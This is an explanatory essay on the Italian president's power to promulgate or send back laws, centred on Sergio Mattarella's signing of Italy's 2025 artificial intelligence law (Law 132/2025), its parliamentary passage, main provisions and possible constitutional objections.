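# Sergio Mattarella's promulgation of Italy's artificial intelligence law of 2025

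## What an Italian president may do with a law that Parliament has passed

Sergio Mattarella, who signed Italy's framework law on artificial intelligence in September 2025, has been the country's president since February 2015. Before that he sat for more than three years on the Constitutional Court, which decides whether laws comply with the Constitution.

Italy is a parliamentary republic, and its president does not run the country. The prime minister and the other ministers make policy, and they stay in office only as long as both chambers of Parliament, the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate, have confidence in them. Parliament and regional delegates elect the president, who serves for seven years and has no programme to carry out. *Il Presidente della Repubblica e l’attività legislativa nella XIX Legislatura*, by the constitutional lawyers Lauro and Tira (2025), describes the office as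 a neutral power that works by influence, warning and restraint. The president exerts much of that influence on legislation, because no law takes effect until the president has signed it.

### From bill to law

Under Article 87 of the Constitution, the president must authorise a government bill before ministers can present it to Parliament. In practice this is a light check, because the Chambers can rewrite the whole bill and members of Parliament can table their own without his permission.

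Article 73 gives the president one month to promulgate a law after both Chambers have approved the same text, or less if an absolute majority in each Chamber has declared the law urgent. In promulgating a law, the president formally declares that Parliament has passed it and orders everyone to observe it. The law is then published immediately in the official gazette and normally comes into force on the fifteenth day after publication.

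Instead of signing a law, the president may use Article 74 to return it to the Chambers with a message giving his reasons and ask them to vote on it again, a step known in Italian as *rinvio* and here as referral back. He can do this once. If the Chambers pass the law again, he has to promulgate it. Casanova (2022), in *Il rinvio presidenziale delle leggi nell’esperienza costituzionale italiana*, therefore treats promulgation as a duty to Parliament that the president can only postpone.

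Some scholars have suggested that the duty to promulgate has limits. In December 2004 President Carlo Azeglio Ciampi referred a reform of the judiciary back to Parliament, which passed it again in 2005 with some changes. Several scholars thought that Parliament had ignored his most serious objection, which concerned the powers of the judges' own governing council, and they raised the possibility of a second referral or an outright refusal, but Ciampi signed the law. Casanova thinks a president could refuse in extreme cases, for instance where only one Chamber has approved the text, so that there is no law to promulgate, or where signing would expose the president to trial for high treason or an attack on the Constitution. He concedes that these cases are probably only theoretical.

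Under Article 89, a presidential act is valid only if the ministers who take responsibility for it countersign it. When the president promulgates a law or refers it back to Parliament, the countersignature is now a formality, and the decision belongs to the president. This was less obvious in 1949, when Luigi Einaudi made the first referrals. The prime minister, Alcide De Gasperi, seems to have had misgivings, and the ministers responsible for the subject countersigned in his place. A government could still in theory block a referral by refusing to countersign, but this would bring it into open conflict with the president.

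Parliament can also delegate lawmaking to the government on a set subject, within set principles and a set time, as it did in the AI law. Under such a delegation (*delega*), the government adopts a legislative decree, which has the force of law and which the president issues under Article 87. Article 74 does not cover legislative decrees, so no second vote can oblige the president to sign one, and he arguably has more power to refuse a legislative decree than an ordinary law. In February 2011 President Giorgio Napolitano declined to issue a legislative decree on municipal taxation because the government had skipped a step that the delegation required. In urgent cases the government can also adopt a decree-law, which applies immediately but lapses unless Parliament converts it into a law within sixty days. The president issues the decree-law and promulgates any conversion law.

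Unlike a constitutional judge, the president examines a law once, before it is in force and without hearing any parties, and Parliament can overrule him. The Constitutional Court can later strike down a law even if the president signed it without comment. A judge who doubts the constitutionality of a law that matters to a pending case can suspend the case and refer the question to the Court, and the national government and the regions can challenge each other's laws directly. A law that the Court finds unconstitutional ceases to have effect, and Parliament cannot revive it just by voting again.

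### When presidents send a law back

Presidents rarely send a law back to Parliament. From 1948 to the end of the last legislature in October 2022, they promulgated more than 16,600 laws and sent back about 61, fewer than four in every thousand. Of those, Francesco Cossiga, president from 1985 to 1992, sent back more than twenty and Mattarella one.

Mattarella referred a law back to Parliament in October 2017. The law was meant to stop banks and funds from financing the makers of anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Financing cluster munitions was already a crime in Italy, in line with an international convention that Italy had ratified. Under the new text, senior managers of banks and other authorised financial firms would have faced only an administrative penalty for conduct for which anyone else could go to prison. Mattarella saw an evident conflict with the principle of equality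 and with Italy's treaty obligations. The legislature ended soon afterwards, and Parliament did not pass a corrected version until December 2021. Lauro and Tira found no further referral up to December 2025, and there appears to have been none in 2026.

The requirement that a conflict with the Constitution be "evident" comes from practice. Article 74 obliges the president to give reasons for returning a law but does not limit what they may be. According to Casanova, early presidents mostly objected that Parliament had not found the money for a law, and Cossiga in his later years in office also objected to the substance of laws. Ciampi then settled on manifest unconstitutionality as the threshold, meaning a conflict that is plain from the text rather than a doubt that the Constitutional Court can resolve later. Mattarella has kept to that threshold.

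Scholars disagree about which objections a president may raise to a law. Some would allow only constitutional objections, because a president who judges a law on its merits becomes a political actor. Casanova reports that most writers also allow objections on the merits, as long as the president is not pursuing a political agenda of his own. Others accept only objections of what they call "constitutional merit", meaning that the law would indirectly harm the working of the Constitution. Casanova doubts that any of these limits would work in practice, because a president who dislikes a law can nearly always find an article of the Constitution that it violates.

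His reading of the text seems right, but presidents have a practical reason for restraint. Parliament has re-passed only two laws unchanged after a president sent them back, both in 1992, and Cossiga had objected to the merits of both. When a president has objected on constitutional grounds, Parliament has tended to give way. Casanova admits that two cases are limited evidence. The president decides whether a defect meets the threshold of being "manifest", but Lauro and Tira point out that the word describes how easily a defect can be seen, not how serious it is. A clumsy mistake may therefore qualify while a grave but arguable threat to a fundamental right does not.

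### Letters and quiet persuasion

Mattarella usually signs a law that an earlier president might have sent back to Parliament, and writes a letter to accompany it. He addresses the letter to the presidents of the two Chambers and often to the prime minister. The Quirinale, as the presidency is called after its palace in Rome, makes the letter public, but it has no legal force. Ciampi wrote the first such letter.

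Sometimes a president has an obvious reason to sign a law despite objecting to part of it. At the turn of 2024 Mattarella signed the annual competition law although one article, which automatically renewed street-trading concessions for twelve years, seemed to him plainly incompatible with European Union law. Italy had promised the EU to pass the law by the end of 2023 as part of its recovery plan, and delay would have put that commitment at risk. The article was also likely to have little effect, because Italian courts and town councils were already setting aside a similar rule, as EU law requires them to do.

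The letter of 15 April 2025 is harder to explain. On that day Mattarella promulgated Law 63/2025, which grants benefits to victims of collapses on roads and motorways of national importance. Parliament had in mind the Morandi bridge in Genoa, which fell on 14 August 2018 and killed 43 people, but it wrote the law in general terms. Mattarella objected that someone hurt in the collapse of a minor public road suffers the same loss as a victim on a national motorway, so excluding them breached the principle of equality. He was firm on this point but more tentative about the choice to help only victims of road collapses, asking why Parliament had left out schools, hospitals and sports venues.

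Mattarella also objected that the law discriminated by ranking civil partners and unmarried cohabitants below spouses and children. One provision named spouses and cohabitants but left out civil partners. He added that the law's benefits for children had to go to all children, whatever the legal relationship between their parents. Finally, he objected to a clause that let later administrative acts add new beneficiaries and new kinds of disaster without giving officials any criteria for doing so. He thought this violated the principle of legality.

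Mattarella signed the law despite the objections in his letter, because he saw in Parliament's decision "a significant expression of solidarity" with bereaved families. Lauro and Tira are not persuaded. No European deadline was pressing, and by Mattarella's own account some of the provisions were unconstitutional and others probably were. If the threshold for referral is manifest unconstitutionality, they argue, this law met it, and solidarity was no reason to hurry it into force. They also conclude that a president who finds such defects and then decides whether it is opportune to stop the law is making a political judgement, though not a partisan one, however technical the language of his letter. A letter also requires less of Parliament than a referral, which sends the law back to both Chambers for debate and a vote.

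One argument for promulgating the law is that a referral would have delayed benefits for families who had already waited more than six years, in order to correct defects that mostly left other people out. Courts can correct some of those defects. A judge can read "children" as Mattarella did, and the Constitutional Court can extend a benefit to people whom Parliament wrongly excluded. Lauro and Tira ask what the letter added if judges could make these corrections without it. The argument for promulgation is weakest for the open-ended clause about administrative acts, which the Chambers could presumably have corrected in a few lines.

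Mattarella also acts before a law reaches him, by persuading ministers and the parliamentary majority to change the text. This mostly happens in private, but one case became public in May 2025. The government wanted a special procedure, run from the Interior Ministry, for anti-mafia checks on the planned bridge over the Strait of Messina. Mattarella objected, and the government dropped the clause. Matteo Salvini, the infrastructure minister, said the clause would have made the checks tougher. The president's office replied in a public note that it would have allowed exceptions to the anti-mafia code and had appeared only hours before the cabinet met. Two days later Salvini's party, the Lega, promised to take the president's suggestions into account.

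That summer, according to press reports that Lauro and Tira collect, Mattarella asked for five unrelated provisions to be removed from a decree-law on the economy, and a Senate committee took them out within hours. He also objected to three provisions in a decree-law on sport and signalled that he would send the conversion law back to Parliament if they stayed. The majority removed them, although this meant another vote in the Chamber of Deputies when the decree was close to lapsing. The threat of referral therefore still has some force, even though Mattarella has not sent a law back since 2017.

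Lauro and Tira accept that this kind of persuasion works and lowers the risk of a later referral, but they object that outsiders can seldom check it. In April 2025 Mattarella issued a decree-law on public security that 237 jurists condemned in a joint appeal, and he made no public comment then or when he promulgated the conversion law. Newspapers reported that he had obtained changes beforehand, but citizens have to take this on trust. A president who has helped shape a text may also find it awkward to refer it back if the government has met only some of his objections.

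### The autumn of 2026

Mattarella has continued in the same way. On 8 October 2026 the Chamber of Deputies gave final approval, by 227 votes to 164, to a new electoral law that combines proportional representation with a bonus of seats for the winner. He promulgated it the next day, according to Sky TG24's *Mattarella ha promulgato la legge elettorale* (2026). He did not refer it back to Parliament or write a letter about it. La Stampa's *Mattarella firma la legge elettorale e accelera il verdetto della Consulta* reported that some constitutional scholars had doubts about his choice, and that a quick signature brings forward the Constitutional Court's verdict.

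The letters that followed concerned smaller matters. On 15 October he signed a law creating a national day of paper recycling and complained to the Chambers that there were now too many such days. Il Tempo's *Mattarella richiama le Camere. Freno sulle giornate nazionali* (2026) counted 51, twenty of them added by the current Parliament. Schools, which are supposed to mark them, could not keep up. His objection concerned good sense in lawmaking and fell well short of any constitutional threshold.

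In November he signed a reform of civil protection, the service that handles disasters, which Parliament had passed on 21 October. The reform exempts political authorities, emergency workers and volunteers from punishment for some offences of negligence. In a letter quoted in Sky TG24's *Legge su protezione civile, Mattarella firma ma muove rilievi* (2026), he questioned whether it was wise to write separate rules on criminal liability for one sector after another, since other professions would ask for the same, and called for a single coherent framework.

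Mattarella raised the Constitution again over the agriculture law. The Senate had approved it with 76 votes in favour, none against and 64 abstentions, as Italpress' *Dal Senato via libera al ddl Coltiva Italia, è legge* (2026) reported on 4 November. Mattarella signed it later that month and wrote to the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, and the presidents of the Chambers about its penalties for breaking the rules on gathering truffles. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Mattarella promulga ma scrive a Meloni* (2026) describes his doubts as constitutional. According to the summary in Zazoom's *Mattarella firma ColtivaItalia ma avverte* (2026), he invoked the principle that a private association or company cannot punish people for breaking rules it has set itself. He again left the correction to Parliament and the government. Giorgio Maria Bergesio, a senator from the Lega, which is part of the governing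 coalition, promptly declared that the president's remarks had proved the Lega right, as Targatocn's *Coltiva Italia, Bergesio (Lega)* (2026) reported.

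## How the AI law was made and what it provides, May 2024 to September 2025

The bill that became Law 132/2025 spent sixteen months in Parliament. The cabinet approved it in April 2024, according to Fotina's *AI, final go-ahead from the Senate*, and on 20 May Meloni and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, presented it to the Senate. The Senate passed it on 20 March 2025. The Chamber of Deputies approved it with changes on 25 June, so it returned to the Senate, which gave final approval on 17 September. Alfieri's *Lavoro, ricerca e diritti fondamentali* reported a vote of 77 to 55, with two abstentions.

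### What the Chamber changed and what the opposition disliked

The two versions of the bill, printed side by side in Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), show that most of the Chamber's changes were small. Deputies added references to robotics and small firms, set up a committee of ministers to coordinate publicly funded bodies working on AI, and specified that the use of AI must not expose democratic debate to unlawful interference.

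The Chamber made two deletions that mattered more. It removed the Senate's requirement that AI systems for public use, except those used in military operations abroad, run on servers in Italy. It also dropped a rule that ethics committees must approve the processing of health data for research into medical AI. Researchers still have to notify the data protection authority, the Garante, and can start after thirty days unless it blocks them.

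In September senators could discuss only the Chamber's changes, and any new amendment would have sent the bill back for a fourth reading. The majority voted down every amendment, so the debate, recorded in Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025), consisted mostly of complaints. Lorenzo Basso of the centre-left Democratic Party recalled that his side had wanted the server rule only for strategic and sensitive data. He said the majority had insisted in March on covering everything and had then removed the protection altogether. He was nearly right, though Article 5 still lets public purchasing platforms favour suppliers that keep strategic data in Italian data centres.

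Orfeo Mazzella of the Five Star Movement objected that without ethics committees patients would have remedies only after something had gone wrong. He also asked who would decide what counted as unlawful interference in democratic debate. The law leaves that question open, since the clause has no procedure, supervisor or penalty of its own. His colleague Luigi Nave complained that the law gave citizens no way to understand or contest automated decisions and that nothing prevented dismissals by algorithm. EU data protection law already gives people some rights against fully automated decisions, so the gap is smaller than Nave suggested, but the Italian law does little to fill it.

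Other critics thought the bill too timid. Susanna Camusso, a Democrat, cited figures showing that only 4.7 per cent of Italian firms with more than ten employees invested in AI, and blamed a lack of training. Luigi Spagnolli, from the group representing Italy's autonomous regions, called the bill bureaucratic homework. Licia Ronzulli of Forza Italia, a party in the governing coalition, called it Italy's "digital constitution". Spagnolli's description is harsh, but it fits many of the articles better than Ronzulli's, because those articles state aims and leave others to decide how to meet them.

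### The Commission's comments and Article 3(5)

Italy was legislating on a subject the European Union had just regulated. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state. It bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, with separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. If each country added its own requirements for the same systems, companies would face different rules in each market, which the regulation is meant to prevent.

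The government maintained from the start that its bill avoided this. In its opinion on the first draft, the Senate's constitutional affairs committee accepted that the bill did not overlap with the AI Act and covered only matters left to domestic law. In November 2024, however, the European Commission sent Italy comments on the draft, asking for closer alignment with the Act and the removal of overlapping duties.

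The Senate addressed this point in its March 2025 text by adopting the AI Act's definitions of an AI system and an AI model by cross-reference. It also included Article 3(5), under which the law creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act "for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models". The Chamber kept that paragraph unchanged and added a similar limit to Article 16, which covers the data and methods used to train AI.

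Technology's Legal Edge's *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the law as complementing the AI Act without adding new obligations. This is true of what a company must do to put an AI system on the market, but less true of what people must do when they use AI at work. An Italian accountant who uses a chatbot to draft advice must now tell the client, and the AI Act contains no such general duty for accountants. This duty can be reconciled with Article 3(5) if it is treated as a rule about professions rather than AI systems. But the wording does not make that distinction clear, and a professional accused of failing to tell a client would probably rely on that ambiguity.

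### Principles and exclusions

The final text, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), has 28 articles, the first six of which set out principles. The law promotes the correct, transparent and responsible use of AI in a "human-centred dimension". Developers and users of general-purpose AI must respect human autonomy and decision-making, prevent harm, keep systems explainable and ensure that people can oversee them and intervene. The law also requires cybersecurity throughout a system's life and guarantees people with disabilities full access to AI on equal terms.

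Article 4 requires children under 14 to have the consent of whoever holds parental responsibility before they can use AI technologies or have their data processed in connection with them. Children aged 14 to 17 can consent to the data processing themselves if the information they receive is easy to find and understand. The article includes no method for checking a user's age and no penalty of its own, so its effect depends largely on data protection law and on what companies choose to do.

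Article 6 exempts AI activities that the intelligence services, the armed forces and the National Cybersecurity Agency carry out for national security or defence, along with some police work against serious crime. These bodies must still respect constitutional rights and the clause on democratic debate. Enrico Borghi of the centrist party Italia Viva found the exemption alarming, because it left some of the most dangerous uses of AI to rules that Parliament would not write. The AI Act also excludes military, defence and national security uses, so neither law's detailed safeguards cover them.

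### Decisions that people must take

Much of the law's second part reserves decisions for people. Under Article 7, AI may support prevention, diagnosis and the choice of treatment, but medical professionals must make the decisions. Patients have a right to know when AI is in use, and health services may not use it to ration care by discriminatory criteria. Article 14 allows public offices to use AI to work faster, but the official remains solely responsible for the resulting decision. Under Article 15, judges make every decision on the meaning of the law, the facts, the evidence and the ruling. Until the AI Act is fully in effect, any use of AI in the ordinary courts needs the Justice Ministry's authorisation.

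These articles establish who is responsible but give less guidance on how much thought that person must give to a machine's suggestion. An official who approves every recommendation within seconds has arguably complied with Article 14, since the decision is formally hers. Public offices must provide training, which might help, but they have to do so with their existing staff and money.

Professionals such as lawyers, architects and accountants may use AI only for supporting tasks, and their own intellectual work must prevail. Article 13 also requires them to tell clients in clear, simple and complete language which AI systems they use, with no exception for trivial uses. Employers have a narrower duty under Article 11. They must inform workers about AI in the cases already covered by an older decree on employment conditions, which concern automated systems for hiring, managing, monitoring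 or dismissing staff. The law also creates an observatory at the Labour Ministry, with unpaid members, to study the effects of AI on jobs.

The health provisions loosen existing controls the most. Article 8 declares research into medical AI by public and non-profit bodies, and by companies in projects with them, to be of significant public interest. Researchers may reuse health data without new consent from patients if they have removed direct identifiers such as names, and they need only inform patients through a general notice on a website. The loss of the ethics committees therefore matters more, because the Garante's thirty-day review period is now the main outside check before such a project starts.

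### Authorities and money

Article 20 divides supervision between two agencies. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) promotes AI and oversees the bodies that certify AI systems' compliance with the rules. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) supervises the systems, with inspections and penalties, and is the contact point for EU institutions. The two agencies jointly run test environments in which companies can develop systems under supervision. In finance, the Bank of Italy, the stock market regulator and the insurance regulator supervise AI. The Garante and the communications regulator keep their existing powers.

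Ronzulli told the Senate that the bill provided for an independent supervisory body, but AgID and ACN are not independent in the sense that the Garante is. Marco Lombardo of the centrist party Azione objected that the government appointed the heads of both agencies, and the Democrats had proposed a separate authority. The AI Act allows a government agency to supervise AI but requires national authorities to act independently and without bias. ACN must also promote AI in cybersecurity, which is in tension with inspecting it.

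Article 23 authorises investment of up to one billion euros, the figure that drew most attention, in the shares of companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum technology and telecommunications. Some would be small, innovative firms with operations in Italy, and others larger companies that might become national champions. The money comes from an existing public venture capital fund. Article 27 rules out any new public spending except 300,000 euros a year in 2025 and 2026 for AI experiments at the Foreign Ministry, so nearly everything else in the law, from training judges to running a national AI platform for healthcare, has to be paid for from current budgets. Opposition senators compared the billion unfavourably with French and Chinese plans, and Ronzulli answered that Japan, with twice Italy's population, had invested the same.

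### Copyright and crimes

Article 25 inserts the word "human" into the copyright law of 1941, which now covers works of the human intellect, including those made with the help of AI, as long as they result from the author's own intellectual work. A novelist who uses a chatbot to tidy up her sentences keeps her rights, but someone who publishes whatever a one-line prompt produces probably has none, and judges will have to decide the many cases in between. To train AI, companies may copy works they have lawful access to, within the limits that Italian law already sets for text and data mining. Outside research, those limits include the right of authors to opt out. The Senate rejected a motion asking the government to consider ways of paying the authors whose works train AI.

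Article 26 adds a general aggravating circumstance to the criminal law, which can lengthen a sentence by up to a third, for crimes in which AI served as an insidious means, made it harder for the victim or the authorities to defend themselves, or made the consequences worse. Using AI to deceive people into not exercising a political right, or into exercising it against their will, now carries two to six years in prison. Using AI to manipulate markets carries two to seven years and a fine of 25,000 to six million euros, and using it to rig the price of unlisted securities carries the same prison term. Mining text or data in breach of copyright also becomes an offence.

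The best-known change is a new crime, Article 612-quater of the criminal code, on harmful deepfakes. Suppose a man uses AI to put a former colleague's face and voice into a video in which she seems to mock her clients. He sends it to a group chat that some of the clients read, and one of them drops her. Prosecutors would have to prove that:

- he passed on, published or otherwise spread the video;
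- he did so without her consent;
- somebody had used AI to falsify or alter the images or voice;
- the result could deceive people into thinking it genuine;
- it caused her unjust damage.

They would also have to show intent, as for most serious crimes in Italy. If convicted, he would face one to five years in prison.

This article would not apply if he had kept the video on his own computer, or if it had been a cartoon that could fool nobody. It also would not cover an identical video made by hand in ordinary editing software, although he might still be guilty of defamation. The lost client makes damage fairly easy to show in this case. Where the victim has suffered only embarrassment, the courts will have to decide how much is enough to count as damage.

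She must also normally file a formal complaint, a *querela*, before prosecutors can proceed, and the general time limit is three months from the day she learns of the offence. Prosecutors can proceed without a complaint if the victim cannot look after her own interests because of age or infirmity, if the target is a public authority attacked because of its functions, or if the deepfake is connected with another crime that they must prosecute even without one. If he had used the video to extort money from her, for instance, they would not need her complaint.

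Julia Unterberger, who leads the autonomous regions' group, welcomed the new offence as a protection for women, who she said are the victims in 99 per cent of cases of faked pornography. The article covers any deceptive and harmful content, sexual or not.

### What applied at once and what waited for decrees

The law took effect on 10 October 2025. From that day, prosecutors could charge people with the new crimes, the new copyright definition applied, and professionals had to tell clients about the AI systems they used. The rules reserving decisions for doctors, officials and judges also took effect. Article 17 now sent civil cases about how an AI system works to the ordinary courts rather than to justices of the peace. AgID and ACN took on their roles the same day but did not yet have all the necessary powers.

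For the rest, Parliament delegated lawmaking to the government, with twelve months to adopt legislative decrees on three subjects:

- Training AI (Article 16). The government was to set rights and duties for the use of data, algorithms and mathematical methods in training, with compensation, injunctions and penalties for breaches, and to send disputes to the specialised business courts. Where the AI Act applies, it could not add further obligations.
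- Adapting Italian law to the AI Act (Article 24, paragraphs 1 and 2). This covers the authorities' powers to demand information, inspect without notice and impose fines, as well as rules for police use of AI. The same paragraphs ask for AI courses in universities and professional bodies, more science and mathematics in schools, and the possibility of fair pay for professionals that reflects the risks of using AI.
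- Unlawful AI (Article 24, paragraphs 3 to 5). Here the government was to provide ways of blocking and removing illegal content and to create crimes for failing to adopt safety measures when this endangers life, public safety or the security of the state. It was also to link criminal liability to the control a person really has over a system, adjust the burden of proof in claims for damages, and regulate AI in criminal investigations.

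The government has to send its draft decrees to parliamentary committees, but it can adopt those on training and on unlawful AI after sixty days even if the committees have not given their opinions. Borghi objected to delegating criminal law to the government because Parliament would give up the debate at the point where it mattered. Lombardo's objection was more practical: companies were waiting for the decrees to find out what they could do with AI, and Parliament had spent more than a year on principles. Both objections have merit, and the extent of the delegated powers is also relevant to the constitutional doubts about the law. Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* (2026) reports that the decree adapting Italian law to the AI Act came into force on 23 October 2026.

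### Was it the first such law in the EU?

Denmark passed an act supplementing the EU's AI Act in May 2025, four months before the Italian vote, and it came into force on 2 August. ADVANT Nctm's *Italy has its law on artificial intelligence* (2025) called Italy the first EU country to supplement the AI Act with national legislation, which is wrong as stated. Member states also had to name their authorities by 2 August, a deadline that Italy's law missed by about two months.

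The Danish act is much narrower. It names the authorities and gives them powers to inspect and to punish breaches, starting with the practices that the AI Act bans. It has no chapters on doctors, judges, professions, copyright or deepfakes. Resta and Riccio (2025), two law professors writing the day after the final vote, put the claim more carefully in *Il ddl AI è legge*, saying that the Italian law aspires to be the first comprehensive national statute on AI, coordinated with European rules. That version holds up reasonably well if "comprehensive" refers to the number of subjects in one text. Most of the binding rules for companies that build AI were already in the AI Act, which applies in both countries. Denmark was ahead on enforcement, since Italy had left many of its authorities' powers to a later decree.

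On the day of the vote Alberto Barachini, the junior minister responsible for information and publishing, made a similar claim about the deepfake crime, telling AGI (2025) that it was among the law's innovative safeguards "at world level". France had already extended its criminal code to AI-generated images and voices in May 2024. Italy's maximum sentence of five years is much higher than France's for ordinary deepfakes, but French prosecutors do not have to prove that the victim suffered damage.

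## The signature of 23 September 2025 and what it shows

Mattarella signed the AI law in Rome on 23 September 2025, six days after the Senate's final vote and within the month that the Constitution allows. An Italian law takes its date from the president's signature, so this one is formally Law no. 132 of 23 September 2025. Meloni and Nordio, who had presented the bill, countersigned the law. The Gazzetta Ufficiale published it on 25 September, in issue no. 223, and it came into force on 10 October, the fifteenth day after publication.

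The law opens with a short formula stating that both Chambers have approved it and that the president promulgates it. A closing formula orders that the law, bearing the seal of the state, be included in the official collection of Italian legislation, and requires everyone concerned to observe it and ensure that others do. Nordio's name appears twice at the foot because the justice minister also endorses each law as keeper of the seal. The formulas leave no room for the president's opinion, and the same wording appears in the law on road collapses, which Mattarella signed in April 2025 despite having serious objections.

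Mattarella had explained his view of promulgation in March 2024, in *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica, Sergio Mattarella* (2024), a speech to a delegation from a journalists' health fund. He complained that some people begged him not to sign laws they thought he could not possibly agree with, while others took his signature as agreement. He said that he signs a law's promulgation, not the law itself, and that his signature certifies that both Chambers have approved the same text and that it contains no evident unconstitutionality. If he held a law back over a possible doubt, he said, he would be doing the Constitutional Court's job. He contrasted his position with that of Italy's kings, who shared the power to make laws and whose assent expressed agreement.

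### No letter for AI, a letter for St Francis

Mattarella appears to have signed the AI law without public comment. Web and news searches turn up no letter or statement about it from the Quirinale. In a survey published in December 2025, Lauro and Tira discuss three accompanying letters from 2024 and 2025, none of them about this law. Newspapers usually print such letters, so one about this law would be hard to miss.

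He did write one fifteen days later, on 8 October, when he signed a law making 4 October a national holiday in honour of St Francis of Assisi, a patron saint of Italy. Under a law of 1958, the day was already a civil observance, a lesser category, for both St Francis and St Catherine of Siena. Parliament had deleted St Francis from the old law but left the rest in place, so the date was now a full holiday for him and a civil observance for St Catherine. The two categories have different legal effects. The observance allowed schools to mark the day with special activities, but the holiday would close them.

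BlogSicilia's *Festa di San Francesco, Mattarella promulga la legge ma chiede correttivi* (2025) reproduced the letter the same day. Mattarella asked Parliament to choose between the two categories, probably by abolishing the civil observance, and to clarify whether the holiday also honoured St Catherine. He added that laws should be clear and unequivocal. He had signed this one because of its significance and because his remarks did not concern the Constitution. Lauro and Tira think he should have sent it back, since it was not urgent and had support from parties on all sides, so Parliament could have corrected it quickly.

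Mattarella is evidently willing to write to Parliament about a fairly small drafting mistake, which is some evidence that he found no similar mistake in the AI law, or none he thought worth mentioning. It is weaker evidence that he had no larger objections. Nobody was likely to defend the muddle over the two saints, but a letter about the government's power to create crimes would have drawn him into a dispute between the majority and the opposition.

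The speed of the signature is weak evidence of what Mattarella thought of the law. He signed the law on road collapses 26 days after the final vote and the St Francis law after seven, and he criticised both, the first at length.

### The power to write crimes and training rules

Critics had given Mattarella some grounds for objecting to the AI law, but most of their complaints were political and have to be restated to count as constitutional ones.

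Borghi complained that Parliament was delegating criminal law to the government. Two articles of the Constitution are relevant. Article 76 limits such delegation, including by requiring guiding principles and criteria. Article 25 allows punishment only under a law already in force when the act was committed. Italian courts accept legislative decrees as law for this purpose if Parliament has made the basic choices.

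Parliament made some of those choices in Article 24 of the AI law, which limits the new crimes to failures involving safety measures that create a concrete danger. But Parliament set no minimum or maximum sentence, even though the crimes may cover negligent as well as intentional failures.

Article 16, on training AI, gives the government more freedom. Parliament chose the courts that would hear disputes but let the government decide even which cases need rules.

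These delegations are easier to defend because the Constitutional Court has very seldom struck down a delegation for being too vague. It reads loose criteria together with the purpose of the law and the rules already in force. The ban on adding to the AI Act's obligations also narrows Article 16. How much guidance Parliament must give is a question of degree, so a manifest breach is difficult to show. I think Article 16 comes closer to a breach than the delegation on crimes does.

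Mattarella also had a practical reason to wait. The government would have to submit each legislative decree for his signature, and he could assess a criminal offence more easily once its definition had been drafted.

### A law that is supposed to cost nothing

On the day the Chamber voted, the Democrats complained in Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025) that the bill lacked resources. Article 81 of the Constitution requires a law that creates new costs to provide the means of paying for them. The AI law is supposed to create none beyond the small sum for the Foreign Ministry. That is difficult to believe, because ACN has to inspect AI systems and the national agency for regional health services has to design, build and run an AI platform for doctors and patients, each with the staff and money it already has.

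The government can reply that public bodies often take on new work by cutting back on something else. Italian accounting rules also require the government to explain which existing resources will cover the new work when it proposes a law of this kind. A critic would need the agencies' budgets to prove that explanation wrong, so any defect is not plain from the law's text.

In February 2023, Mattarella promulgated a law with a clearer problem, the conversion of a decree-law that extended many deadlines. In a letter quoted by AgroToday, he told Parliament that the funding was insufficient over time and that Parliament would have to add funds in the next suitable law to comply fully with Article 81.

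Mattarella had little room for manoeuvre in February 2023. According to the Quirinale's *Il Presidente Mattarella ha promulgato la legge di conversione del DL 198/2022* (2023), he signed the law on 24 February, the day it reached him, when the decree was within days of lapsing. The AI law faced no such deadline, so a referral would have been easier to justify if its funding had been plainly missing. *Considerazioni minime sul Comunicato della Presidenza della Repubblica del 15 aprile 2025*, by the constitutional lawyer Mario Panebianco, treats missing funding as one of the two main grounds for a referral, alongside evident unconstitutionality.

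### European law and the two agencies

Article 117 of the Constitution requires Italian laws to respect European Union law, so the Commission's November 2024 comments on overlapping duties also bore on the bill's constitutionality. By the time the law reached Mattarella, the Senate had added the limit in Article 3(5). Article 1(2) goes further by requiring the whole law to be interpreted and applied in conformity with the AI Act. If a duty seems to conflict with the Act, a judge can read it narrowly or, if that fails, set it aside. After those changes, it would have been hard to call the remaining overlaps manifestly unconstitutional.

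Mattarella had accepted weaker assurances in December 2023, when he signed a ban on producing and selling cultivated meat, which the government had notified to the Commission. The Quirinale's *Il Presidente Mattarella ha promulgato il ddl sulle carni coltivate* (2023) reported that ministers had promised in a letter to comply with any comments the Commission might make. The Commission's comments on the AI law, by contrast, came while the Senate could still change the text.

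The independence of AgID and ACN, which Lombardo and the Democrats had questioned, is a harder problem. For most AI systems, the AI Act requires authorities to act independently, which is a looser standard than the "complete independence" EU data protection law requires of bodies such as the Garante. A government agency can arguably meet this looser standard if ministers do not interfere in its cases.

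The AI Act requires a data protection authority, or a supervisor appointed under equally strict conditions, to oversee high-risk systems used in policing, border control and the courts. Article 20 of the Italian law names the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN), which answers to the prime minister, as the market supervisor and makes an express exception only for finance.

This comes closest to a plain conflict between the two texts. The best answer is that Article 20 also preserves the Garante's powers, and the decree adapting Italian law to the AI Act could make the Garante responsible for supervising these systems. Since Parliament had left the details to that decree, Mattarella could reasonably regard the problem as one still to be resolved rather than a manifest breach. A letter asking the government to resolve it would have been useful, and at least as justified as the one about St Catherine.

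His signature settled none of these questions. The regions had sixty days from publication, until 24 November 2025, to challenge the law directly before the Constitutional Court. Judges have no such deadline for referring questions to the Court, so someone on trial for spreading a deepfake, for example, could ask the judge for a referral.

### What can be read into the silence

The signature shows that Mattarella did not use his power to send the law back. By his own account of promulgation, it also means he saw nothing clearly unconstitutional in it. That is probably true of the AI law, but his practice does not always match his account. When he signed the law on road collapses in April 2025, he wrote in a letter that parts of it did not appear to be in line with the Constitution. Panebianco remarks that if the notice containing that letter had no heading, a reader could mistake it for a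 referral back to Parliament. He counts seven such dissenting promulgations under Mattarella up to that point.

The signature is no evidence that Mattarella approved of the government's AI policy. On the day of the road-collapse letter, he told a conference on young people and newspapers that he had several times promulgated laws he disagreed with and thought wrong, because Parliament had passed them and it was his duty. He would have signed the AI law whether he admired it, disliked it or had no strong feelings about it.

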